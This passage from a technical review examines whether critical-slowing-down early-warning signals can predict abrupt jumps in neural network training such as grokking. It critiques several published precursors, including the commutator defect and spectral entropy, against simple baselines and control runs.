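In simulations based on the two real records, the variance trend did little better than guessing, even though the simulated data contained the kind of transition that the theory assumes. When Boettiger and Hastings instead fitted both models to each simulated record and compared the fits, they separated the two groups of ice-core simulations without an error. The 121 points therefore contained enough information, but the sliding window lost it. This comparison favours the fitted models, because the same models generated the data. Still, a researcher with about a hundred checkpoints and good reason to expect a fold should consider fitting a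 fold model directly. With the 16-point record, even model fitting caught only 34% of transitions at a 5% false-alarm rate.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found that measuring simulated honeybee colonies more often over the same period did not produce a reliable warning. A colony that was losing stability gave no lasting significant signal within 365 days, whether they sampled it every few hours or every few months. In much longer simulated records, the signal took about 1,600 days to become significant.

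They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives: five that collapsed after a mite infestation and five treated hives that survived. They scored each indicator by the probability that a collapsing hive would show a stronger trend than a surviving one, so 0.5 is chance. With daily averages, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With readings every 20 minutes, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. The decline in average temperature scored highest, at 0.57 with daily averages and 0.66 with 20-minute readings. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but without the survivors for comparison, the rising trends in the collapsing hives could have been mistaken for successful warnings.

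A shortage of measurements is unlikely to explain the negative result in epilepsy. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes in the brains of 28 people, covering 105 seizures. Each analysis window lasted about 20 seconds and contained about 4,000 measurements. The researchers compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, then repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times.

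About one in seven of the 1,647 recording sites passed this test, but at most of those sites variance and autocorrelation were lower before seizures, the opposite of what slowing down predicts. After further checks, recordings from only two or three people showed signs of slowing down, at 1–2% of their sites. Daily rhythms such as sleep accounted for much of the variation in both statistics. Wilkat and colleagues also suggest that seizures may not come from the kind of bifurcation that the method assumes, a problem that more data wouldn't fix. A training run can also have rhythms, such as repeated passes through the data or a cyclical learning rate, and the comparison data should include them.

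### Records chosen because they ended in a jump

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows how choosing records by their outcome can create a warning signal. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that recovers from most losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. All the parameters were constant, so the population never came closer to a bifurcation, and every extinction happened by chance. They then selected 266 simulations that ended in extinction and examined the 500 measurements before each collapse.

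Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in these records than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance usually does so through a quick run of losses. Successive measurements during that run resemble one another and lie far from the average, so both statistics rise in the last windows. Until that run, these populations were no closer to collapse than the others, but the bias is easy to overlook because each rising trend did precede a collapse.

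The same thing can happen if a researcher trains 50 networks, keeps the 20 that grokked and looks for a signal before each jump. The analysis should include all 50, with the runs that didn't jump truncated at the same steps as the runs that did. Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid the fallacy because they produce a complete set of outcomes. Such replication is much easier with training runs than with lakes, at least for small networks.

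### Dense logs of a few quantities

The simplest improvement is to record a few numbers at every step instead of saving more checkpoints. These could include the loss on fixed groups of examples, the projection of the weights onto a chosen direction, the size of the gradient and the learning rate. Fifty numbers per step would take about 29 megabytes over 143,000 steps. Saving a 160-million-parameter model at every one of those steps would take about 46 terabytes, since each copy takes about 0.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

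Most of these quantities take almost no computation, but measuring the loss on fixed examples requires running them through the model. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 sequences, and running a sequence through the model without updating the weights takes about a third of the computation of training on it. Checking 100 fixed sequences at every step would therefore add about 3% to the run's computation.

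Logging several quantities is useful because slowing down may appear in only one of them. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of juveniles, adults and their predators in which warning signals appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the noise acted on the juveniles alone. However, the researcher must choose the quantities before training, and a run that jumps after three relaxation times still covers only three before the jump, however often the researcher logs.

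### Forking a run

Copies can provide what a short run lacks. A researcher loads one checkpoint, starts many copies that see the data in different orders, and measures how far they spread apart. If the noise adds a variance of σ² per step and the relaxation time is τ, the variance between the copies after n steps is

(σ²τ/2)(1 − exp(−2n/τ)).

The variance between forked runs first grows as σ²n, where n is the number of steps since the fork, then levels off at σ²τ/2. Doubling the noise variance σ² doubles both the early growth and the final level, while doubling the relaxation time τ doubles only the final level. Forked runs can therefore distinguish weaker recovery from stronger noise, which a single variance estimate can't do.

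If the relaxation time is 1,000 steps, running 100 copies for 2,000 steps each estimates the variance to within about 14%. That takes 200,000 training steps for one checkpoint, or 1.4 times the length of a full Pythia run. With 20 copies, the total falls to 40,000 steps and the error rises to 32%. A single run already at equilibrium would reach the same accuracy in about half the total steps, but the control parameter would be changing throughout, whereas it changes for only 2,000 steps when the copies run in parallel.

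In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used forks to test when the outcome of training stops depending on chance. They trained two copies from the same checkpoint with different data orders, then measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. When they forked a small image classifier at the start of training, the error rose sharply along the line. When they forked it after 2,000 steps, about 3% of the run, the error no longer rose sharply. Two networks can drift apart within the same region of low error, so this result doesn't show that the copies had an equilibrium.

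Forks can also show whether noise triggers a jump, because if it does, the copies would jump at widely scattered steps. The copies need the optimizer's internal averages as well as the weights, but many public checkpoints contain only the weights. Without those averages, the first 1,000 steps or so of a fork would mostly reflect Adam rebuilding them.

### Pushing the weights

Displacing one of two copies of the model and timing its return takes far fewer training steps than measuring spread, because both copies can use the same minibatches and most of the noise cancels in the difference between them. If the relaxation time is 1,000 steps, following the pair for 2,000 steps takes 4,000 training steps in total. Doing this at ten checkpoints would add 28% to a run of Pythia's length, or half that if the original run is exactly reproducible and can serve as the undisplaced copy. Estimating recovery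 from fluctuations requires a window of around 100 relaxation times to detect even a doubling of the recovery time.

Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, tried this kind of test on a laser near its threshold, the power at which it starts to emit light. They briefly changed how much light the laser lost and timed its response. Noise made individual responses near the threshold so variable that the researchers averaged 100 at each power. A training experiment with shared minibatches should need fewer repetitions, but curvature differs between minibatches, so a single push is still weak evidence.

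The size of the push mattered too. With one-microsecond pulses, the response was slowest at the threshold, but there was no advance warning because the laser didn't respond when it was well below the threshold. With 2.5-microsecond pulses, the response time rose beforehand, but it peaked at 98% of the threshold and then dropped abruptly, because the longer pulses temporarily switched the laser on instead of just disturbing it. A researcher can check for this in training by halving the push. If the difference between the copies doesn't also halve throughout, the push was too big to measure local recovery.

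An earlier laser experiment disturbed the pump power instead and found no slowing down, because changing the pump power below the threshold doesn't disturb the light intensity. When Marconi and colleagues raised the pump power steadily, the slowest response came after the threshold, and faster ramps delayed it further. Their formula predicted the slowest response at 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4% beyond the threshold for three increasingly fast ramps. So if the control parameter changes quickly, even a direct test of recovery can give its clearest signal too late.

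### Computing the curvature

A researcher can calculate curvature from a single checkpoint without waiting for any fluctuations. If v is a direction of length 1 and ε is a small number, the Hessian H multiplied by v is approximately

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)]/(2ε).

Multiplying the Hessian of the loss by a unit vector v takes two gradient calculations. The dot product of the result with v is the curvature along v, so tracking one known direction takes little compute. This also works on public weights if the training data are available. Converting the curvature into a relaxation time still requires the learning rate and the optimizer's scaling.

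Finding an unknown critical direction is harder. Repeated multiplication by H quickly finds the direction of largest curvature, but before a fold the critical direction has curvature close to zero, and many other directions usually do too. Suppose the largest curvature is 100 and the lowest is 0.01 below the next one. A simple search for the lowest would need about 10,000 multiplications to shrink the components along unwanted directions by a factor of e. The Lanczos method, which combines the results of all the multiplications, usually needs far fewer. If 200 are enough and each gradient uses as much data as a training step, the search takes about as much compute as 400 training steps.

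The number of examples can also limit how accurately curvature is measured. If the curvature of individual examples along a direction has a standard deviation of 1 and a true average of 0.01, a researcher needs 40,000 independent examples to reduce the standard error to 0.005, half the true average. Halving the true average quadruples the number of examples needed for the same relative accuracy.

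## Testing published warning signals against the theory

A precursor is anything that changes before a jump, and critical slowing down is only one kind. Other precursors can also be useful, but the case for them depends on how often they came before a jump, how often they appeared without one, and whether they predicted jumps better than a trivial rule. Tipping theory gives a reason to expect a precursor in an untested network only if that precursor reflects slower recovery.

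Recent studies of abrupt learning propose four signals: a measure of curvature, an entropy, an exponent fitted across model sizes, and the variance of answer lengths. None of these is a recovery rate, so each needs a further argument to connect it to the theory.

### The commutator defect

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Yongzhong Xu tracks the commutator defect. Starting from the current weights, Xu takes a small gradient step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B, returns to the start, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. If the results are w_AB and w_BA, the gradients at the start are g_A and g_B, and the step size is η, the defect is

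D = ‖w_AB − w_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖),

where the double bars denote length. The order matters only if the first step changes the gradient used for the second, which requires curvature. Xu measures five pairs of minibatches every 100 to 500 steps and takes the median. The alarm goes off when this median first exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. Each pair takes four gradient calculations, so measuring every 100 steps adds about 20% to the computation if the minibatches are as large as those used for training.

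Xu set this rule in a companion paper on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, then applied it unchanged to the SCAN and Dyck tasks. This was good practice because it ruled out tuning the threshold to the new runs. The learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001 for SCAN and from 0.00003 to 0.01 for Dyck.

The paper reports a positive lead time in 11 of 11 SCAN runs and 15 of 15 Dyck runs. The SCAN count leaves out a run that grokked at step 2,500 without an alarm, so the alarm preceded grokking in 11 of 12 cases. The list of Dyck runs shows a positive lead for all 15 that grokked, although the paper gives the count as 14 elsewhere.

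The length of the lead depends heavily on the definition of grokking. The main analysis dates grokking to the point where test accuracy stays at 98% or more for three evaluations. A later analysis of six runs uses the first step at which accuracy reaches 95%.

| Run | Alarm | 95% first reached | 98% sustained | Lead before 95% | Lead before 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,700 |
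| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

The alarm comes first under either definition, but in the third Dyck run, 6,500 of the 7,300 steps of lead came after the network had reached 95% accuracy. The alarm at step 200 in all three Dyck runs is also suspiciously early. Measurements are 100 steps apart, so step 200 is one of the three measurements that set the baseline, and the defect may have been responding to memorisation.

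### What a rising defect says about recovery

The defect is roughly a curvature divided by the size of a gradient, so it can rise because curvature grows or because gradients shrink. Under cross-entropy, both usually shrink as the network fits its training data, and the defect alone doesn't show which shrinks faster. Anyone who uses it should also log the size of the gradients.

The single-direction model used earlier for the noisy update shows what to expect before a fold. There the gradient on a minibatch is hx + ξ, where h is the curvature, x the displacement and ξ the sampling error. Reversing the order of two steps changes the result by η²h|ξ_A − ξ_B|, which gives

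D = h|ξ_A − ξ_B| / (|hx + ξ_A| × |hx + ξ_B|).

As h falls towards zero under constant noise, hx becomes small compared with ξ, and the defect falls in proportion to h. The defect in this direction should therefore fall as a fold approaches, but the alarm triggers only on a tenfold rise. In a real network, other directions with higher curvature could hide the fall. If growing curvature caused the defect to rise, that would mean either faster recovery in those directions or an approach to the overshooting instability, where the statistics behave differently. In this model, making minibatches a hundred times larger would also raise the defect about tenfold without any change in the network.

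### A fit with lead time on one side and total time on the other

Xu fits the lead time Δt in the 11 SCAN runs to the step t at which each run grokked:

Δt = 0.149 × t^1.18, with R² = 0.990.

Xu takes the exponent above 1 to mean that slower runs get proportionally earlier warnings. However, the lead time Δt is the grokking step t minus the alarm step, so t appears on both sides of the fit. The alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. In slow runs, Δt is therefore almost equal to t, and the two will correlate closely whatever the alarm measures.

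We can see how much of the result this explains by replacing the defect with a warning at step 1,000 in every run.

| | Commutator defect | Clock set to step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN runs warned before grokking | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dyck runs warned before grokking | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Exponent fitted to the 11 SCAN runs | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| R² of that fit | 0.990 | 0.985 |

The clock does as well as the defect on every line, although it uses no information about the network. However, 1,000 was chosen here after the results were known, which gives the clock an advantage. A clock also automatically gives an exponent above 1. For example, when t doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, the lead triples from 1,000 to 3,000.

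The fitted formula also predicts impossible lead times for runs that grok after about 39,000 steps, because the alarm would have to come before step zero. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, it predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps, but the measured lead was 112,000. The corresponding Dyck formula has the same problem for runs that grok after about 51,000 steps.

Someone watching a live run can't use the formula to work out t from the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 1,500, the formula has two solutions, with grokking at about step 4,700 or about step 29,000. For an alarm after about step 2,400, it has none. In the data, too, runs with the same alarm step grokked at very different times. Three SCAN runs had their alarm at step 1,000 and grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. Two others had the same learning rate and an alarm at step 1,500, and grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

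A fairer test of the defect compares the alarm step itself with t. In the same 11 runs, the alarm step grows as about t^0.28 (R² = 0.56). The alarm tends to come later in slower runs, but this is at least partly because the learning rate, which the researcher already knows, slows both events.

### Runs that never grok

The strongest evidence against using the alarm as a forecast comes from Xu's own companion paper, which covers six arithmetic operations, two of which never led to grokking. In those two, the defect still rose to 30–50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold threshold. In the four that did lead to grokking, it reached 500–2,000 times the baseline. These final sizes don't overlap, but Xu acknowledges that the separation is clear only in retrospect, because the two groups follow overlapping paths before grokking. A higher threshold, such as 100 times the baseline, would separate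 these groups but delay the alarm, so its practical value would depend on how much lead time remained.

The later paper claims "no false positives" for six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked, not that none set off the alarm. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires counting alarms in runs that stayed at low test accuracy.

The alarm also misses many fast transitions. In the companion paper's sweep, the same four operations grokked at all six learning rates. With three seeds per combination, that makes 72 runs, but only 43 had a detectable alarm and entered the fit. At learning rates of 0.003 or more, the alarm came at about the same time as grokking. At the highest rates, the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60.

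Xu's tests on two new tasks, Dyck and SCAN, eliminated some rival signals that would have looked like reliable precursors from modular arithmetic alone. In modular arithmetic and Dyck, the weights' path became less concentrated in a single direction before grokking, but in SCAN it was still becoming more concentrated when the network grokked. One singular value of the attention weights separated from the rest before grokking in modular arithmetic, but after grokking in Dyck and SCAN.

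Another signal in the companion paper has a better record against controls. Xu collects ten successive weight updates into a matrix and tracks the gap between its second and third largest squared singular values. The gap fell before or at grokking in all 12 runs that grokked, by a factor of 40 on average, and it fell in only one of 12 runs that never grokked. Those controls had no weight decay, however, so the signal may detect weight decay rather than the approach of generalisation. The gap also scales with the square of the update size, so it would fall 40-fold if every update shrank by a factor of 6.3 and their pattern stayed the same. Runs with weight decay on the two operations that never grokked would be a harder test.

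### Interventions on the defect

Xu also tested whether changing the defect would change when grokking occurred. In modular arithmetic, raising the defect had no effect, even when Xu pushed the weights along the commutator direction by up to 500 times the length of a gradient step.

The new tasks gave mixed results. On Dyck, a single push moved grokking earlier, from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and repeated noise at right angles to the gradient moved it earlier by about 40%. Removing the part of the gradient outside the learned subspace delayed it to about step 4,500. On SCAN, a single push prevented grokking within the training budget. Penalizing the gradient outside the subspace also prevented it, but removing that part of the gradient only delayed it, even though removal should be the stronger measure.

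The claimed acceleration in SCAN is doubtful. With added noise, grokking occurred at about step 8,500, which the paper describes as 32% faster than the fastest baseline run. The baselines took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps, so it was about 11% faster than the fastest. In the main experiment, three undisturbed SCAN runs at the same learning rate all grokked by step 7,200, so the effect could easily be ordinary variation between runs.

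None of these interventions measures stability, although comparing each pushed network with an unpushed copy would have tested whether the pushed network recovered.

### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over different directions. They record the activity just before the output layer for 512 fixed training examples and calculate the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. If p_k is the share of the k-th eigenvalue in the total and d is the number of directions, the normalised entropy is

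H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d.

H is 1 if the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, H declined from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at grokking, which came at step 14,360 on average. A separate rule, which flags a drop in H of more than 0.05 within a short window, was triggered before grokking in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps.

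The threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking in the same runs, so it was not fixed beforehand. Individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Truong and colleagues later trained five more runs with the same settings. In three of them, the entropy at grokking was above 0.609, so a steadily falling entropy would not yet have crossed the threshold when grokking occurred.

They then fit the number of steps left before grokking, s, to the distance between H and the threshold H*:

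s = 245,000 × (H − H*)^1.65.

The fit uses 1,428 measurements and has an R² of 0.543. The measurements come from only ten runs, and neighbouring measurements are closely related, so they provide far fewer than 1,428 independent tests of the forecast.

Truong and colleagues describe the exponent as consistent with critical slowing down, but the formula implies that the entropy changes faster as s shrinks. Solving the formula for the gap gives H − H* proportional to s^0.61, so the gap closes at a speed proportional to s^(−0.39). The values below follow from their fit.

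| Steps left | Gap to the threshold | Decline per 1,000 steps at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.161 | 0.008 |
| 6,000 | 0.106 | 0.011 |
| 3,000 | 0.069 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.022 |

The entropy falls almost three times as fast with 1,000 steps left as with 12,000 left. An exponent of 1 would mean a constant speed, and the approach would slow down only if the exponent were below 1.

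Acceleration doesn't rule out a fold either. In the fold equation, the state sits at a distance √|λ| from the point where it disappears. If λ rises steadily, the time left is proportional to the square of that distance, so the exponent is 2. The state then speeds up towards the threshold even as it recovers more slowly from disturbances. The exponent describes the average path, not the return to it after a disturbance, which is where critical slowing down would appear. To look for that slowing, a researcher would have to analyse how the entropy fluctuates around its trend, and the roughly 143 measurements per run before grokking are barely enough for two separate windows of 70.

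### How good the entropy forecast is

The study's most impressive figures are an error of 3–4% and about 12,000 steps of advance warning. The error applies to a forecast made one step before grokking. At that point, simply predicting that grokking would happen within the next 200 steps would be off by at most 1.4% of the average run.

The advance warning starts when the forecast error first drops below 20%, on average at about step 2,000. A researcher can identify that moment only after the run has grokked. A forecast can also be within 20% without using the network at all. Predicting each of the five later runs from the median grokking step of the other four gives errors of 2%, 5%, 8%, 32% and 56%, so three of the five forecasts would count as accurate from step zero.

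Still, the entropy probably does help predict the remaining time. In a comparison on almost the same measurements, the gap explained 51% of the variation in remaining time, while the weight norm explained 7%. That comparison left out the number of steps already taken, the obvious alternative predictor, but a straight-line fit to it would explain only about 12% of the variation in the five later runs. Truong and colleagues recommend an error margin of about 6,000 steps in either direction for the forecasts, which is wide for a run of 14,000 steps.

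The signal has also produced a clear false alarm. In a simple feedforward network trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. On a task of composing permutations of five objects, all ten networks grokked, but the rule for detecting the decline gave a warning in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the short runs, in which the detection window took up too much of the training.

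Truong and colleagues also intervened by mixing 10% of another example's activity into each example's before calculating the loss. This delayed grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. When they also held the weight norm to its usual path, the delay was longer, and two of 30 runs failed to grok within 50,000 steps. This suggests that the norm alone doesn't account for the delay. The earlier experiment, which held the norm at different levels, tested a separate question. But mixing also blurs the information that the output layer receives, which could slow learning whether or not entropy matters. Truong and colleagues list altered gradients as a possible side effect.

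### An exponent that requires the grokking date

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, treats gradients like stress in an earthquake model. Wang marks the largest 10% of a gradient's components as active. Each active component passes 30% of its value to its neighbours in a random graph. This can activate the neighbours in turn, and the process runs for up to 20 rounds. An avalanche's size is the total number of activations. Wang fits the size of the largest avalanche to N^D across networks with different numbers of weights N. Random, unrelated gradients give D = 1.

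In networks trained on addition modulo 59, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it. In small networks learning the XOR function, D rose from below 1 to above 1. XOR has only four possible inputs and no separate test set, so this was abrupt learning without the usual delay between training and test accuracy. Wang ran the procedure on copies of the gradients and confirmed that the measurement hardly affected D.

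The crossing can't serve as a warning, because it is evident only when Wang measures time relative to the epoch at which each run grokked. Calculating D also requires a set of networks of different sizes, so a single run isn't enough.

A second result comes closer to a forecast and includes runs that never grokked. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 for the group that grokked and 1.75 for the group that didn't, and Wang reports that the groups' values diverged 100–200 epochs before grokking. But Wang sorted the runs by outcome before calculating D, and the two groups contained different selections of network sizes. Across all sizes, grokking occurred between epoch 29 and epoch 3,000, so some runs in the first group may already have grokked by epoch 100. To test the signal, a researcher would need to calculate D for new networks at a fixed epoch, before knowing which will grok.

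Wang uses "criticality" differently from tipping theory, to describe avalanches whose sizes follow a power law and grow with the system. An avalanche spreads through a single saved gradient and involves no training time, so we can't use its size to estimate how quickly the weights would return after a disturbance.

### A variance peak at the jump

*Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) comes closest to using a standard early-warning statistic, because it measures a variance. During reinforcement learning on a single problem, accuracy rose abruptly, and the variance in the model's answer length peaked at the same time. The paper compares this peak to the rise in a material's response at a critical point, and reproduces the peak in a toy model where answers are random walks on a network of 8,000 nodes.

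A peak in the variance of answer length that coincides with the jump gives little or no lead time. It can also arise without a critical point, because the answers are a mixture of old and new behaviour. Suppose unsuccessful answers average 200 tokens and successful ones 600. If a share p of answers succeeds, the difference between the two groups adds 160,000 × p(1 − p) to the variance. That is 14,400 at p = 0.1 and 40,000 at the peak, p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, the rise in accuracy to 10% would be as easy to notice as the rise in variance.

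Another explanation, from the toy model, is that answer lengths follow a broad power-law distribution at the transition. The shape of the distribution can help to distinguish the two explanations, since a mixture should have two groups of lengths with changing proportions, while the toy model predicts a long tail. In either case, the variance is measured across text generated at nearly fixed weights, so it would not show whether the weights were recovering more slowly.

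Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, extend the toy model to many problems at once, where learning has a fast stage followed by a slow one. They use the change between stages to time an intervention on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they locate that change from bends in the curves of reward and answer length, which become visible as it happens. Briefly training the model on its own correct answers at that point improved later results. The same training at step 400 sharply reduced the model's ability, which then recovered only to its previous level. The bends are a practical marker of the transition, but using them this way doesn't require advance warning or slower recovery.

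### What these signals achieve as predictors

The commutator defect has the best-designed test of the four signals, with a threshold set on one family of tasks and applied to two others. The test shows that the loss landscape changes measurably before grokking over a wide range of learning rates. It has not yet shown that the signal predicts which runs will grok, or when, better than elapsed training time does. Spectral entropy gives a rough estimate of progress for one kind of network on one kind of task, once the threshold has been set from earlier runs. Wang's exponent and the variance of answer lengths describe transitions that have already happened or are under way.

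*Learning-at-Criticality* appeared in *Chinese Physics Letters*, while the studies of the commutator defect, spectral entropy and gradient avalanches are preprints. The replications they describe were run by the same researchers, on networks with at most about 1.5 million weights. Xu has released code, as have Truong and colleagues, who invite others to report positive or negative results. According to Xu, the SCAN and Dyck experiments take about 24 hours of computation on a single Apple computer, so an independent group could repeat them with many more runs that never grok.

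## Families of models at increasing scale and public releases

The signals tested so far come from single runs, in which each set of weights develops from the one before. In a scaling series, developers usually train each model from new random weights, so a small model's fluctuations can't affect the next larger one.

Autocorrelation reveals recovery only when a displacement persists from one measurement to the next, which does not happen between separately trained models. Suppose each model's score is a smooth function of its size plus a deviation that depends on its random seed. The deviations of neighbouring models are then independent, so their autocorrelation is zero on average whether or not a threshold is near.

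The lag-1 autocorrelation measured across a family of models will often differ from zero, because the trend in scores is hard to remove. For example, suppose eight models, evenly spaced in size, have scores that rise from 3% to 97% exactly along an S-shaped curve. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line leaves residuals with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.22. With fifteen models over the same range, it is 0.64. The value is higher because models closer together on the curve have more similar scores, not because any model is recovering from a disturbance.

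Using the same random seed at every size doesn't link the models either. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. They tested small networks on counting sequences longer than those in training. Performance jumped at a certain size with seed 93 but rose almost in a straight line with seed 205, although the data and settings were the same.

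### Carry-over between models

The theory applies more directly when a developer starts a model from an earlier model's weights. The two models then resemble two widely spaced checkpoints of a single run. If the relaxation time is 10,000 steps and the new model trains for another 100,000, only about 0.00005 of a displacement remains, so displacements persist only along directions that relax very slowly.

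Inherited weights can still affect when a transition happens. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which transferring embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents its inputs, from a weaker model shortened the delay before grokking. When models in a series inherit weights, they are not independent trials, and a jump may come earlier than it would if they were trained from scratch.

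Models can also influence each other through data, when a developer trains one model on text that an earlier one wrote. The earlier example of a model training on its own output carries over if each model has one number x and learns the average of its data. If a share q of the data comes from the previous model and the rest has the average m, then

next x = (1 − q)m + q × present x + noise,

and the lag-1 autocorrelation between models is q. If q rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the autocorrelation rises with it and the variance grows almost fivefold. The slowing down is again real, but recovery takes place over generations of models instead of optimizer steps. It would also be very hard to detect. With eight generations, the error on an autocorrelation of 0.3 is about 0.34.

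### Scale as a control parameter

Even when nothing carries over from one model to the next, scale can serve as a control parameter, as temperature does in a phase diagram. Physicists draw such a diagram by preparing separate samples at different temperatures, letting each one settle, and recording its state, so no sample has to cross the threshold. Model size can take the place of temperature if each model has settled by the end of training. The slow-driver condition then holds automatically, because a model's size doesn't change while it trains. The relevant fluctuation is the variance among models of the same size trained with different random seeds.

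Variance between seeds has a different meaning from variance within a run. Chen and colleagues distinguish a seed ensemble from a thermal ensemble, in which steady noise takes a system through its possible states in fixed proportions. In their 30 runs on addition modulo 97, the seed sets both the starting weights and which half of the examples is used for training. That half stays fixed, so the differences it causes don't average out during a run. Physicists call such fixed randomness quenched disorder. A larger spread between seeds may therefore mean weaker recovery, or that the outcome depends more on the starting weights or the data.

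Chen and colleagues also found that the variance of the squared weight norm across runs peaked at epoch 118, while average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. Although this peak looks like a warning, small differences in timing between runs could produce it even if stability never changes. If all runs follow the same curve, which changes at rate v, and their timing varies with a standard deviation of δ, the variance across runs is about (vδ)², which is highest where the curve is steepest. Recalculating the variance after aligning the runs by the epoch at which each one grokked would show how much of the peak comes from timing.

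The time to grok can vary more near the boundary between runs that grok and runs that don't. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, repeated ten settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time to grok was typically 8% of its mean, but 18% in a setting near the boundary. If the true spread were the same everywhere and roughly Gaussian, one of the ten estimates would reach 18% only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real, though it comes from a single setting. Greater variation in when the jump happens also doesn't show that the weights recovered more slowly beforehand.

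### Finite-size scaling

A gradual change can look steep, so a steep rise at one system size doesn't establish a sharp transition. A phase transition is strictly sharp only in an infinitely large system, and in a finite one it is rounded. Researchers use finite-size scaling to check whether the rounding disappears in a consistent way as the system grows. The method requires one variable for the system's size and a separate control parameter that moves the system through the transition.

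Bi and colleagues used this method to study grokking on addition modulo a prime p. Their size variable is the group order, the number of elements in the set being added, which here equals p. Their control parameter is the fraction of all p² possible sums used for training. They used the same two-layer transformer throughout, and the same training examples for all 50 seeds at each setting. The seeds therefore differ only in starting weights and the randomness of optimization, which makes this ensemble easier to interpret than one in which the data also vary.

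Their order parameter, the concentration of internal activity in five directions, compares shares of the activity's variance on examples held out from training:

m = log(share of the five largest / share of all the others).

If five directions account for half the variance, m is 0. With natural logarithms, m is 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

### Why they reject width and parameter count

Researchers usually measure a network's size by its width, depth or number of weights. Bi and colleagues object that changing any of these produces a different kind of model instead of a larger version of the same system. They instead increase a prime, p, which extends one family of tasks and leaves the network and training procedure unchanged. They use only primes because other numbers would introduce smaller groups within the main one. They acknowledge that if p became large enough, the fixed network might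 run out of capacity, and the cause of any boundary could change.

Wang varied parameter count, training networks with 81 to 2,001 weights on XOR. The networks jumped between epoch 12 and epoch 134, depending on their size. Comparing sizes at a fixed epoch therefore mixes networks that have jumped with networks that have not.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) compares three model sizes, which also differ in the way Bi and colleagues object to. From the smallest model (0.82 million weights) to the largest (85 million), the number of layers rises from 4 to 12, the width from 128 to 768 and the number of attention heads from 8 to 12. Verma leaves a full finite-size analysis to studies with a denser grid.

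Chen and colleagues estimate scaling exponents without choosing a size variable. They take trained networks with 500 hidden units, merge the units in pairs, and compare how strongly the units interact before and after merging. The resulting exponents agree with direct estimates to within 1–10%. But the calculation reduces 500 × 500 interactions to two averages, and both estimates come from networks of the same size, so their agreement can't replace a test at several sizes.

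In an ordinary scaling series of language models, model size is the control parameter, which leaves no separate size variable for finite-size scaling. That analysis would need a grid of models that varies both model size and a second variable, such as the share of a certain kind of training data.

### The Binder cumulant

To locate the boundary, Bi and colleagues use a ratio based on the Binder cumulant,

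U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote an average over seeds. Multiplying every m by the same number leaves U unchanged, so U depends on the shape of the distribution and not on its scale. At a phase transition, fluctuations have the same shape at every size once they are rescaled. Curves of U against the control parameter should therefore cross at the same point for all sizes. In a gradual change there is no reason for them to share a crossing.

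These illustrative distributions show how U behaves.

| Values of m across seeds | U |
|---|---|
| Gaussian around zero | 0 |
| Half at +1, half at −1 | 0.67 |
| Tightly grouped around a nonzero value | About 0.67 |
| One in five at 1, the rest at 0 | −0.67 |
| Exponential, with most values small and a long tail | −1 |

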